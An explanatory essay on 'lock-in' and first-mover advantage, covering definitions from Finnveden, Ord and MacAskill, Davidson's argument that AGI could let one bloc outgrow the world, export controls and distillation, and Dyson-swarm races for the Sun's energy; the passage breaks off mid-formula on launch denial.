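# Lock-in and the first movers of space expansion: how early control could shape the long-run future

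## What lock-in means and why expansion matters to it

In writing about the long-term future, "lock-in" means an event after which the range of likely outcomes is much smaller for some important feature of civilisation, such as who governs, how people divide resources, or which values the powerful act on. Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence and the settlement of space could cause lock-in, possibly this century, and that whoever leads at that time could shape what happens for millions of years. Others doubt parts of this claim.

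Suppose two blocs of countries, North and South, are about equally strong on Earth. North lands machines on an asteroid, where they mine and refine rock to build solar panels and copies of themselves. North's stock of equipment doubles every year. South starts the same programme three years later with equally good machines. By then North has eight units to South's one. Because both stocks double at the same pace, the ratio stays at eight to one, but the absolute gap grows from 7 units when South begins to 7,168 ten years later. If both keep expanding until all the sites and sunlight are taken, North ends up with eight-ninths of them.

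Jordan Stone, who writes on space governance, describes a danger of this kind in *3 stages of competition for the long term future*. When industry uses its own output to expand, most of its growth comes late, so a small head start can become a very large imbalance of power. One reader replied that any bloc with such industry would also run it on Earth, where everyone would be racing to grow, and that no serious rival would stay out of the race for even a year.

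If South does sit out three, North will own most of the energy in the solar system. That alone doesn't settle what North will do with it in a thousand years, whether its founders' grandchildren will agree with them, or whether South could win some of it back. Definitions of lock-in differ on how much of this must be settled before the term applies.

### Three ways to define it

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman count a feature of the long-term future as locked in at some time if there was notable uncertainty about it beforehand and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having any real probability. They use the probabilities that an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like this one, while still treating things like the weather as random.

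Human extinction meets the definition. So does an event in which many independent groups send colonists in different directions and coordination among them becomes permanently infeasible, even though no group wins. Stone, by contrast, writes that several actors competing for the galaxy "basically precludes lock-in". The two positions are compatible because Stone means one actor's control of the future, while Finnveden and colleagues mean that the absence of central control is locked in. It therefore helps to specify which feature is fixed.

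Finnveden and colleagues are most concerned with the lock-in of values. Global value lock-in happens when powerful actors could have ended up with many different values, but afterwards all of them hold values from a much narrower set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They include cases that eventually end but last at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is, such as one that ends when Earth's descendants meet an alien civilisation a billion years from now. North's eight-ninths share could lock in who owns the energy without locking in values, since North's citizens might come to hold almost any values.

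Ord (2020) uses "lock-in" to describe disasters in *The precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival and potential. Ord writes that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures": extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or a dystopia with no way out. Ord calls it lock-in when key aspects of civilisation's future have become "almost impossible to change".

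That test and the predictive one come apart over a ruler who could change course but never will. Imagine one person who governs the whole world, does not age, and commands loyal machine forces. The ruler has imposed a state religion. A single decree would abolish it, and nobody could block the decree. But the ruler's temperament, and a staff of advisers chosen for their agreement, make that decree wildly unlikely in the next ten thousand years. For the subjects the religion is almost impossible to change, and for the ruler it is easy. Ord's wording gives no single verdict until somebody specifies whose options count, which is why Finnveden and colleagues avoid it. Artificial agents make the problem worse. A designer can build an agent to dislike certain changes, and it is then unclear whether the agent is unable to make them or merely unwilling. On the predictive definition the religion is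 locked in, whatever the ruler could do on a whim. (A generous reader could take Ord's "almost impossible" to mean "extremely improbable", and then most of the disagreement goes away.)

The predictive definition has a weakness too, as its authors admit. It treats a junta that freezes its first guess about the good society the same as a society that has deliberated for centuries, stays open to argument and is simply unlikely to change its mind.

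Cases like the ruler's lead the philosopher William MacAskill to drop the term "lock-in" for most purposes. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill objects that the term suggests a state nobody can leave, when some of the central worries are about people who could change society and won't. Defining lock-in as any state that persists doesn't work either. A loose version would include a pleasant, open society that happened to last for thousands of years, and a strict version would leave out a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust.

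MacAskill prefers the term persistent path-dependence, which describes an effect that could easily have failed to happen if history had gone differently, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes the expected value of civilisation even in the very distant future. His example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant world power after the creation of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Even if the winner's system of government later changed beyond recognition, so that no particular state of society persisted, the outcome of that contest could still affect how well things go.

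MacAskill calls the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best available, and treats lock-in, so defined, as a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp boundary between the two. Which term people use still affects what they look for. Suppose a world ruler has only just taken power, has not settled on a doctrine, and might still abdicate or spend a century reflecting. The range of values that could prevail may still be wide, so value lock-in may not have happened. MacAskill would still count the seizure of power as persistently path-dependent, because dictators tend to entrench themselves and never have to hear opposing arguments.

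*Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of the lock-in research group Formation Research, grants that "persistent path dependence" may be more precise but keeps "lock-in" because it gets the point across.

### Five pictures of the future

How much a head start matters depends on how open the future is to begin with. *AGI and Lock-in* sets out five possible claims about what will become of intelligent life:

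- Humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years.
- Darwinian pressure will spread life through the stars and shape it into whatever reproduces best.
- Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent beings to one particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- The choices of intelligent beings will stay unpredictable for good, so that at no point could anyone foresee the following thousand years.
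- Many features of society could become stable for millions or trillions of years, in any of many different shapes, and early events would decide which shape.

A first mover is the actor that begins a stage of expansion before its rivals, and its values matter most in the fifth of these pictures. Early extinction ends every actor's influence. Under strong Darwinian pressure, the values that spread fastest replace the first mover's, and under moral convergence any first mover would end up with about the same values. If the future stays permanently unpredictable, the effects of early influence become random. The claim that first movers could determine the future therefore depends on the fifth picture or something close to it, and a critic can challenge the claim by showing that any of the other four is plausible.

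Finnveden and colleagues defend a limited form of the fifth picture. They argue that AGI would make such stability technologically feasible, but not that it is likely. They think permanent unpredictability is improbable, but allow that someone could reasonably argue for extinction, Darwinian spread or moral convergence as the probable end point. For instance, almost nobody may want to build an institution with a goal they could not later revise.

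An obvious objection to the fifth picture is that civilisation has been in constant flux so far. MacAskill answers with the example of a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. The example shows that past flux doesn't imply permanent flux. It isn't by itself a reason to think that civilisation resembles a roulette wheel, and MacAskill supports that comparison by pointing to particular technologies that could remove the causes of change.

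### Dominance on Earth and the problem of exit

The most important of those technologies is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Finnveden and colleagues assume roughly human-level ability, since superintelligence does not seem important to their argument. AGI matters for lock-in because an institution run by such systems would not depend on staff who age, die and change their minds.

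A lead in AGI, or in anything else, is a decisive strategic advantage if it is large enough to let one actor dominate the world. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that whether a lead is large enough depends on the actor's situation. A technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a bloc that could ruin its enemies might still be unable to govern them or survive their retaliation.

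An actor that used such an advantage might create a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and can control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic could qualify, and so could a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. Bostrom thinks a good singleton could prevent arms races and a wasteful scramble for the resources of space. The danger is that a singleton that went bad would have no neighbours to overtake it, invade it or take in its emigrants, as a state among other states does.

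Under Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if independent space colonies exist within its reach. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution might have to prevent unauthorised space travel, because people who escaped its reach could build a civilisation that eventually threatened it. Finnveden and colleagues add that the danger would probably pass once the institution had sent out its own settlers and controlled all the accessible resources in space. Space travel can therefore end a monopoly on power or make it nearly complete, depending on who goes first and whether others can follow.

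New inventions also unsettle established powers, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism spread. This upheaval would stop at technological maturity, when civilisation has invented nearly every important technology possible. MacAskill expects it to weaken well before then, as fewer possible inventions remain.

### How much lies beyond Earth

Almost all the Sun's energy misses the Earth. The Sun shines in every direction, so at the Earth's distance *d* its light is spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*², so it catches a fraction *R*²/(4*d*²) of the light. With *R* at about 6,370 kilometres and *d* at about 150 million kilometres, that is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than half a billionth. A Dyson swarm (a very large number of solar collectors orbiting a star) that captured only a thousandth of the Sun's output would gather about two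 million times as much sunlight as falls on the Earth.

The Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in the Milky Way, and billions of other galaxies may be within reach of very fast craft that leave soon enough. The number of reachable galaxies falls as the universe expands. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a prediction that in about 150 billion years, travellers will be able to reach only a few dozen of the nearest galaxies.

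MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it. If that is even roughly right, a bloc with firm control of the Sun's energy would also have ample energy to reach other stars.

These figures measure how much is at stake, but they do not show that the contest for it takes place in space. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate economic growth, suggested in reply to Stone that there is so much room for growth on Earth that a leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage without leaving the planet. On that view, the leader would use its advantage in space after gaining it on Earth. Davidson offered this as a guess, and Stone accepted that competition for the Sun's energy might not matter very much.

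### What the strong claim needs

The strong claim is that an early leader would determine much of the long-run future according to whatever values it holds. For this to be true of North, North must have a real lead over South. It must convert that lead into resources, above all energy, before South copies its machines or finds a better design. It must then be the first to reach a large share of the other stars, which an early launch does not guarantee, because a faster ship can leave later and overtake. It must hold what it has taken, which would be much easier under defence-dominance, where holding territory requires far fewer resources than taking it. Finally, its values must stay stable among the people or machines that live there. MacAskill distinguishes secure possession from stable values, and notes that frozen ownership alone would not amount to lock-in, because ideas can spread without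 territory changing hands.

These five conditions must all hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a four in five chance of holding once the earlier ones have held. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about one in three. If one condition's chance is instead one in ten, the total drops to about 4 per cent, and it could not exceed 10 per cent even if the other four were certain.

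The arithmetic covers only this one route. A bloc that dominated the Earth and stopped everyone else from launching would have no rivals, so the links about arriving first and keeping territory would be much more likely to hold, at least until it met aliens or its own settlers broke away. If one link fails, the strong claim as a whole is weaker, but some early influence can survive. If North keeps its stars but its values drift, its three-year lead will still explain who owns what a million years later, though it will explain very little about what the owners value.

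## How a lead on Earth could become dominance

In the example of North and South, a three-year head start left North eight times as large as South, and the ratio then stayed the same because both grew at the same rate. National economies have behaved similarly, with output growing roughly exponentially in recent history and doubling about every 30 years. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both keep doubling every 30 years, the American economy will still be eight times as large a century from now.

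Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers what would happen under superexponential growth, where the growth rate rises as an economy gets larger. An early lead would then widen, and the leader could end up producing more than 99 per cent of world output. Davidson thinks this could amount to a decisive strategic advantage even if the leader never attacked anyone or broke an international norm. He calls the argument speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively.

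### Why a larger economy might pull away

A country that gets richer today can buy more machines but not more workers, who take about twenty years to grow up. AGI combined with capable robots would remove that limit. An economy could spend its output on chips and robots, which would do the work of extra labourers and produce more output to reinvest. If doubling the machines and the workforce only doubled output, the economy would grow exponentially at a fast but steady rate. But a larger workforce would also do more research, and better methods would make the next doubling quicker.

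Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

The growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times current output, so an economy ten times as large grows ten times as fast. If an economy's starting output is Y₀, its output becomes infinite at time t = 1/(k·Y₀), so a larger starting economy gets there sooner.

Suppose two blocs have outputs of 60 and 40, and neither trade nor copy each other's inventions. If k is set so that the larger bloc initially grows at 3 per cent a year, the smaller initially grows at 2 per cent, and the larger bloc's blow-up point is a little over 33 years away.

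| | Start | 90% of the way (year 30) | 99% of the way (year 33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the larger bloc | 60 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Output of the smaller bloc | 40 | 100 | about 118 |
| Larger bloc's share | 60% | 86% | 98% |
| Larger bloc's yearly growth rate at that moment | 3% | 30% | 300% |
| Smaller bloc's yearly growth rate at that moment | 2% | 5% | about 6% |

When the larger bloc is 90 per cent of the way to its blow-up point, the smaller one is only 60 per cent of the way to its own, so their outputs are 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600 and 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100. The smaller bloc has more than doubled its output in 30 years, which is respectable growth by ordinary standards, but its share of the total has fallen from 40 per cent to about 14 per cent and will approach zero as the larger bloc nears its blow-up point.

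The equation must fail before it reaches infinity, because energy and raw materials are finite, a robot factory needs some minimum time to build another, and at technological maturity there is little left to invent. Whether a lead becomes dominance depends on how fast growth gets before it reaches these limits. Davidson makes a rough estimate for a leader with 50 per cent more output than the laggard, a 60 to 40 split. At 3 per cent growth, that leader is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays about 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years allows seven doublings, so the leader has 128 times the laggard's output and more than 99 per cent of their combined total. Davidson thinks physical infrastructure could eventually double in weeks, far faster than the two-year doubling used here.

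Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. One reason is that a few slow steps can hold back everything else. Suppose AI makes nine-tenths of the work of doubling an economy instantaneous, but the last tenth is waiting that nobody can shorten, such as waiting for concrete to cure or a court to rule. At 3 per cent growth an economy doubles in 23 years, so the doubling time would fall to 2.3 years and no further. A 14-year lead would still give the leader about 98 per cent of output. But if half the work is waiting, the doubling time falls only to about 12 years, and the leader's share rises only from 60 per cent to about 70. Davidson's argument therefore depends on a very large acceleration, and economists who expect a modest one can reject it at this first step.

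### Trade and the 50 per cent threshold

The equation also wrongly predicts that the American economy grows eight times as fast as the British one. Countries buy each other's machines and learn from each other's discoveries, so a small country gets much of the benefit of a large world economy.

Davidson accepts this, and concludes that the unit that matters is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading among themselves, they would outgrow it. By the time they were 90 per cent of the way to their blow-up point, the American share would be under 5 per cent. A country or bloc can outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it only if it starts with more than half of world output.

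The threshold matters even if nobody stops trading, because a leader above it can refuse a deal and still become dominant. A leader with 60 per cent can therefore limit itself to trades that preserve its path to dominance. A leader with 25 per cent would see its share shrink towards zero if it refused to trade, and Davidson doubts that it could bargain its way to a majority. The United States has not done so in the past hundred years.

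To judge whether AGI could turn a country's lead into dominance, Davidson uses the precedent of Britain, whose share of world output rose from about 1 per cent in 1500 to about 8 per cent in 1900. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. If AGI gave the United States a similar eightfold relative gain, the ratio would become 8 to 3, or roughly 70 per cent of world output. The same calculation for China, which now produces about a fifth of world output, gives two-thirds.

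This is a thin basis for a forecast, since it rests on one country, Britain, whose rise took four centuries and never brought it near half of world output. A country with 1 per cent of output can also grow eightfold relative to everyone else much more easily than one with 25 per cent, because its growth takes few customers or raw materials from others. The location of AI chips is more direct evidence. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has landed in the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent in China. If AI comes to do most of the world's work, the American share of output could move towards the American share of chips. Even so, somebody has to own the factories and mines needed to make what the AI designs, and most of those are elsewhere.

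An alliance could account for more than half of world output without any help from AGI. By Davidson's figures, the United States has about 25 per cent, the European Union 15, Japan 4, Britain 3, Canada 2 and Australia 1.5, for a total of 50.5 per cent. The bloc would lose its majority if a large member such as Japan left.

No country or small alliance could make everything that growth requires. The standard example is advanced chips, which depend on specialised steps in many countries, including the lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML. If the United States suddenly cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more of these machines.

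Davidson replies that the cost would be large but brief. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, a leader that had produced more than half of world output would still do so. If its economy soon doubled every year, or even every week, it would quickly make up the loss. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get a trade deal that still lets it become dominant.

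That reply depends on the damage being about equal. If a leader with 60 units fell to 15 while the others fell from 40 to 20, the leader would fall below the threshold, and the others could outgrow it. So it matters who controls the scarce steps. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, points to research showing that the United States is less exposed than China, its main rival, to disruption of the semiconductor supply chain.

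### Copying the leader

Davidson finds the objection that technology spreads most convincing. Countries that are behind can copy discoveries that the leading country had to make itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century by adopting existing technology.

Britain lost its lead partly because other countries copied it. *British Economic Growth and Development* reports that they had begun to emulate its Industrial Revolution by the late nineteenth century, and that by the start of the twentieth the United States had the highest income per head. But the United States and Germany overtook Britain mainly because they moved workers out of agriculture later than Britain had and developed their services, while their manufacturing productivity relative to Britain's changed little. This precedent is discouraging for a country seeking dominance,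 because a rival can catch up by reorganising its economy as well as by imitating the leader's machines.

AI gives followers some new ways to copy. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. When a company sells access to a model, rivals can also train their own models on its outputs. Robots and chips are even harder to protect, because buyers can take them apart.

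The leader's own companies would do much to spread its technology abroad. Davidson imagines American AI that instructs German workers in existing German factories to build a new kind of robot. Both sides gain, because the United States has abundant AI labour, while most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials are elsewhere. But the first robots are then in Germany, where they build the next generation. Each sale makes the American seller richer but slightly lowers the future American share of world output, which no single company has a reason to protect. To counter this, the government would have to ban the sales or charge foreigners for what they learn, and a ban could send the customers to Chinese suppliers.

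Davidson thinks a leader would have to make a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. Americans might not want to make themselves and other democracies poorer for the sake of dominance. The effort is easier to imagine if a small group had seized power and could direct the whole economy, or if an alliance were trying to outgrow authoritarian rivals. Davidson thinks the most likely route is an alliance that extends existing controls on chip exports.

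Copying might matter less than this. Suppose followers always copy a new technology six months late. If output doubles every 30 years, the leader's output grows by about 1 per cent during that delay. If output doubles every year, it grows by 41 per cent, and if it doubles every month, it grows by a factor of 64. Copying would therefore hold the leader back only if the delay shrank about as fast as growth sped up.

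Followers might be able to copy the leader's technology if they have good AI of their own to take products apart and work out how to make them, but perhaps not if their AI is six months out of date at a time when six months makes a vast difference. Fewer of the leader's secrets may also leak once AI systems do most of its research and few people know the details. Davidson's argument here depends on how far apart the leading AI systems will be when growth takes off and how long the fast period will last, neither of which anybody has measured. A long boom would give the followers time to catch up in AI and then in everything else.

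### How far behind the followers are in 2026

The first of those quantities has a rough present-day counterpart. Anyone can download the trained parameters of open-weight models, so these models show what people outside the leading companies can obtain. For each model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between a publicly available proprietary model first reaching its benchmark score and its weights becoming public. Several flagship releases were about two to six months behind: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1, 130 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind.

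The gap is wider in some skills. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model matches the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

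These delays are short, and there is no sign that followers are falling further behind as the frontier advances, which supports Davidson's objection. But leading companies may reach a given level well before they release anything, so the true gap could be larger than the public one. Also, a three-month delay is short only because economies still grow slowly. If output doubled every month, the same delay would leave the follower with an eighth of the leader's output.

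How followers keep up matters as much as how closely they follow. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In a joint advisory, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accuse six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American systems. The agencies call distillation the core of the firms' development strategy and conclude that it greatly shortens development and reduces the cost of training.

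Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI models. A Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), cites an American official who said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft.

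If the American official is right, the followers depend on the leader continuing to sell them access, and a determined leader could cut them off. Losing access would only slow them down if the two insiders are right. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who used about 5,000 answers from o1 to help train one of Alibaba's models, warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. But a follower only has to stay close to the leader to stop it from outgrowing the world.

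The United States has begun something like the effort Davidson describes. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad instead of importing them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

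*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, suggests that such pressure works to some extent. Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. These accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies, and the rule is too new to have affected the measured gap. Meanwhile, Z.AI has released a smaller model with a new design that it says matches models three to four times the size.

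Smuggling also weakens export controls. Stewart reports that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. American policy also has competing aims. In its announcement of the rule, BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, also commits the country to promoting "the global adoption of American technology". A government would have to give up that goal if it wanted to outgrow the whole world, but not if it only wanted to stay ahead of China alongside its allies and customers. This fits Davidson's view that an alliance is the more likely candidate.

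### Breaking away from the winners

If a majority bloc outgrew everyone else, it would set a precedent that some of its members could later use against the rest. For example, if 100 people have equal shares of the world economy and 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this may prefer that no majority ever starts the process.

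Davidson gives several reasons why a bloc might seek dominance even though a smaller group could later split from it. People sometimes take such risks, as in coups. Members might use AI to make binding promises never to split. A shared ideology such as democracy could unite the first bloc, while a smaller group would later lack a comparable cause. And if the winner is a single country, its government can stop part of the economy from seceding. Davidson finds the last two reasons most persuasive.

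These safeguards protect different winners, though. Only a country has a government that can forbid secession, and no country produces half of world output today. The alliance that does would have to rely on ideology or promises. Its smaller members would have the most to fear from a second round, so they could reasonably ask for guarantees before joining the first.

### Could one company do it?

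A single company would find it easier to refuse trades that help its rivals, because it has one management and one set of accounts. In Davidson's scenario, the company first gains a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. That would give it nearly all the world's effective cognitive labour. It then has to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital (the machines, buildings and vehicles that carry out the work) before anyone catches up in AI.

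The company couldn't buy as much capital as everyone else owns. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and there are four dollars of capital for each dollar of output, so that would be about $400 trillion. The company would have to start with a smaller stock that builds copies of itself. Davidson generously assumes it has $1 trillion of capital and nine more months of monopoly. If the stock doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion after nine doublings, more than the rest of the world owns.

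The result depends heavily on the doubling time. With a doubling every two months, the company would have about $23 trillion after nine months. With a doubling every year, Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, it would have $1.7 trillion. Davidson therefore thought the scenario unlikely, though "strikingly plausible". The company would need a firm monopoly, extremely fast self-replicating machines, and governments that stood aside while it built an industrial base it could convert to military use.

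In a later note, Davidson raised the odds somewhat. He argued that the clock should start after a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software, rather than at the first AGI. By then the company would have much better AI to design its machines, which makes very short doubling times more plausible.

The monopoly looks unlikely at present. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with Google close behind. A company three months ahead of everyone else would still need to double its capital about every ten days to pass $400 trillion before the others caught up. Davidson doesn't rule the scenario out, because an automated research programme could turn a small lead into a large one.

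### From economic size to domination

Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of the argument, but they could prevent a country with a large economy from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to Russia, because Russia could respond with nuclear weapons. A country with 99 per cent of world output might face the same obstacle, or it might overcome it with technology such as reliable missile defence. But a rival that saw such a defence coming would have reason to act before it was finished, and the leader's rise might then not be peaceful.

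An economic lead on Earth could also be temporary. Once the leader reached the limits of technology, its growth would stop, while those behind it could still grow. Davidson gives the example of a United States with 90 per cent of world output. Other countries would eventually catch up unless the United States had first used its lead to claim resources they could no longer get, above all the sunlight that misses the Earth.

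## The race for the Sun's energy

To claim most of the sunlight that misses the Earth, a country would need far more collectors than it could ever launch. Proposals for a Dyson swarm therefore rely on machines that multiply in space. These machines would mine a planet or asteroid, turn the rock into mirrors or solar panels, and use the extra power to mine faster.

### Taking Mercury apart

The calculation that most of this debate starts from is by Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*. They chose Mercury as the quarry because it is close to the Sun and rich in iron. If builders spread half of Mercury's mass over a sphere the size of its orbit, they would have 3.92 kilograms for every square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. A mirror could be much thinner than that. The model has five assumptions:

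- The builders start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- Collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power throws material into space. The rest goes on breaking chemical bonds, reprocessing and waste.
- Material takes five years to become a working collector in the right orbit.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable.

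At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of solar panels receives about 9 gigawatts of sunlight, of which 300 megawatts remain for lifting rock after losses. Each kilogram needs about 9 megajoules to escape Mercury's gravity, so the first square kilometre of panels lifts 33 kilograms a second. In five years it lifts enough material for about 670 square kilometres of collectors, which then lift far more. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The last batch would need another five years of processing, so the swarm of collectors would be complete after about 36 years.

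The five years is a delay between digging the material up and using it. Stone has described it as essentially the doubling time, but it can't be, because 31 years has room for only six five-year doublings, which would turn one square kilometre into 64. A full swarm needs 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres, or about 55 doublings, so the collecting area must double every seven or eight months on average.

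Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know whether physics allows a civilisation to send probes to every reachable galaxy. Their timeline starts only once machines can mine, manufacture and copy themselves without people, which they treat as plausible over the next few millennia. They assume that humanity is united behind the project and has no rivals. In their model, only energy and the five-year delay limit growth. The model leaves out what it would take to get the first machines to Mercury, build the factories and launchers needed later, and make repairs, as well as shortages of particular materials. Stone suggests that the real limit might be something rare that on-board computers or thrusters need.

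They mention crowded orbits and the difficulty of cooling the planet's core. Heat looks like the worst problem. Pulling Mercury apart takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and if only a tenth of the power goes into lifting, the whole job uses ten times as much. Spread over four years, that is about 1.4 × 10²³ watts. If 1 per cent of this became heat at Mercury's surface, the surface would have to reach about 4,000°C to radiate it away, and iron boils at less than 3,000°C. Launchers that wasted a tenth of the power they used would produce that much heat by themselves.

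The builders could work more slowly, or mine asteroids, which are cold and scattered. Stone prefers asteroids and thinks nobody is likely to dismantle Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details matter little as long as the feedback loop works, because exponential growth would still complete the swarm in a few cycles. This is a good argument that a swarm is feasible, but it doesn't establish when one would be built.

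### Stone's three stages

Stone divides the contest for the long-term future into three stages. In the first, an actor could dominate the Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the contest moves to the solar system, where actors compete for the Sun's energy, and then to the galaxy. Stone's rough guess is that the first stage determines about 70 per cent of the long-term future and the second about 30, with almost nothing left for the third. The third stage matters so little because whoever controls the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving the solar system, for instance by blocking the lasers that push their spacecraft.

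Stone thinks construction of a swarm could start between 2035 and 2060 and take between 20 and 60 years. When a reader asked where that range came from, Stone called it a subjective opinion, based mostly on unpublished changes to Armstrong and Sandberg's model.

Using such a model, Stone estimates that a first mover could have about five times as much energy as the second mover after 36 years. The first mover's collecting area would grow about 80-fold in the first four years of the feedback loop. A rival that started then would need 80 times the original investment to catch up, or $40 billion if the first mover had spent $500 million. A great power could afford that, though Stone doubts that anyone could build and launch so much equipment quickly.

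These figures are for different head starts. Growth of 80 times in four years means doubling every 7.6 months, close to the average rate in Armstrong and Sandberg's model. At that rate, a head start of only about a year and a half gives a fivefold lead, and a head start of four years gives an 80-fold lead. Stone must also be assuming faster construction, because in the original model no mined material is in use until the fifth year.

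The Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts limits how much energy the two swarms can capture. If they capture all of it between them and the ratio is still five to one, the first mover has about 3.2 × 10²⁶ watts and the second 0.6 × 10²⁶. Stone writes that 0.1 per cent of a swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than the Earth. That doesn't fit the Sun's output, a thousandth of which is about two million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth and about 19 billion times the energy humanity uses. A complete swarm that is one-third efficient would generate about 700 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so Stone may have used the number for a whole swarm by mistake, though a two-million-fold advantage would still be overwhelming.

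### Keeping a lead and enlarging it

Claiming the Sun's energy could make a country's temporary lead permanent. In the Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson argues that this would work even if the country's share of the energy only matched its existing share of world output, provided it could hold what it had claimed.

A country could increase its share only if the race for space resources were winner-takes-all, so that a country with 60 per cent of world output could win, say, more than 90 per cent of the solar system. Davidson leaves open whether it would be. Other countries might refuse to let the leader take so much, since they could foresee being dominated afterwards. The leader might overcome their resistance by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty.

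Exponential growth is the most obvious candidate, but as with North and South, the ratio between blocs that double at the same pace changes only if they start at different times. An earlier start can put the weaker bloc ahead. If it starts with 40 units of equipment, two doublings before a stronger rival starts with 60, it will have 160 when the rival begins. This is why Stone thinks a country that trails on Earth could still win in space.

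Collectors can also block one another's light. Stone points out that an actor could build closer to the Sun, in front of a rival's swarm, and that the rival could respond by moving closer still, until the equipment became too hot to work. This could produce a single winner, but not necessarily the first mover. At a tenth of Mercury's distance from the Sun, a swarm needs only a hundredth of the area it would need at Mercury's distance to intercept all the sunlight. A flat plate that absorbed all the light hitting it there would reach about 1,400°C, just below the melting point of iron. A latecomer with better materials could therefore cut off the sunlight to a much larger swarm that an earlier builder had placed further out.

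### Blocking the way to orbit

A leader could also try to stop its rivals from leaving the Earth. In Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), Fin Moorhouse estimates how much debris this would take. The expected number of fatal hits on a rocket is

E = n·σ·v·T

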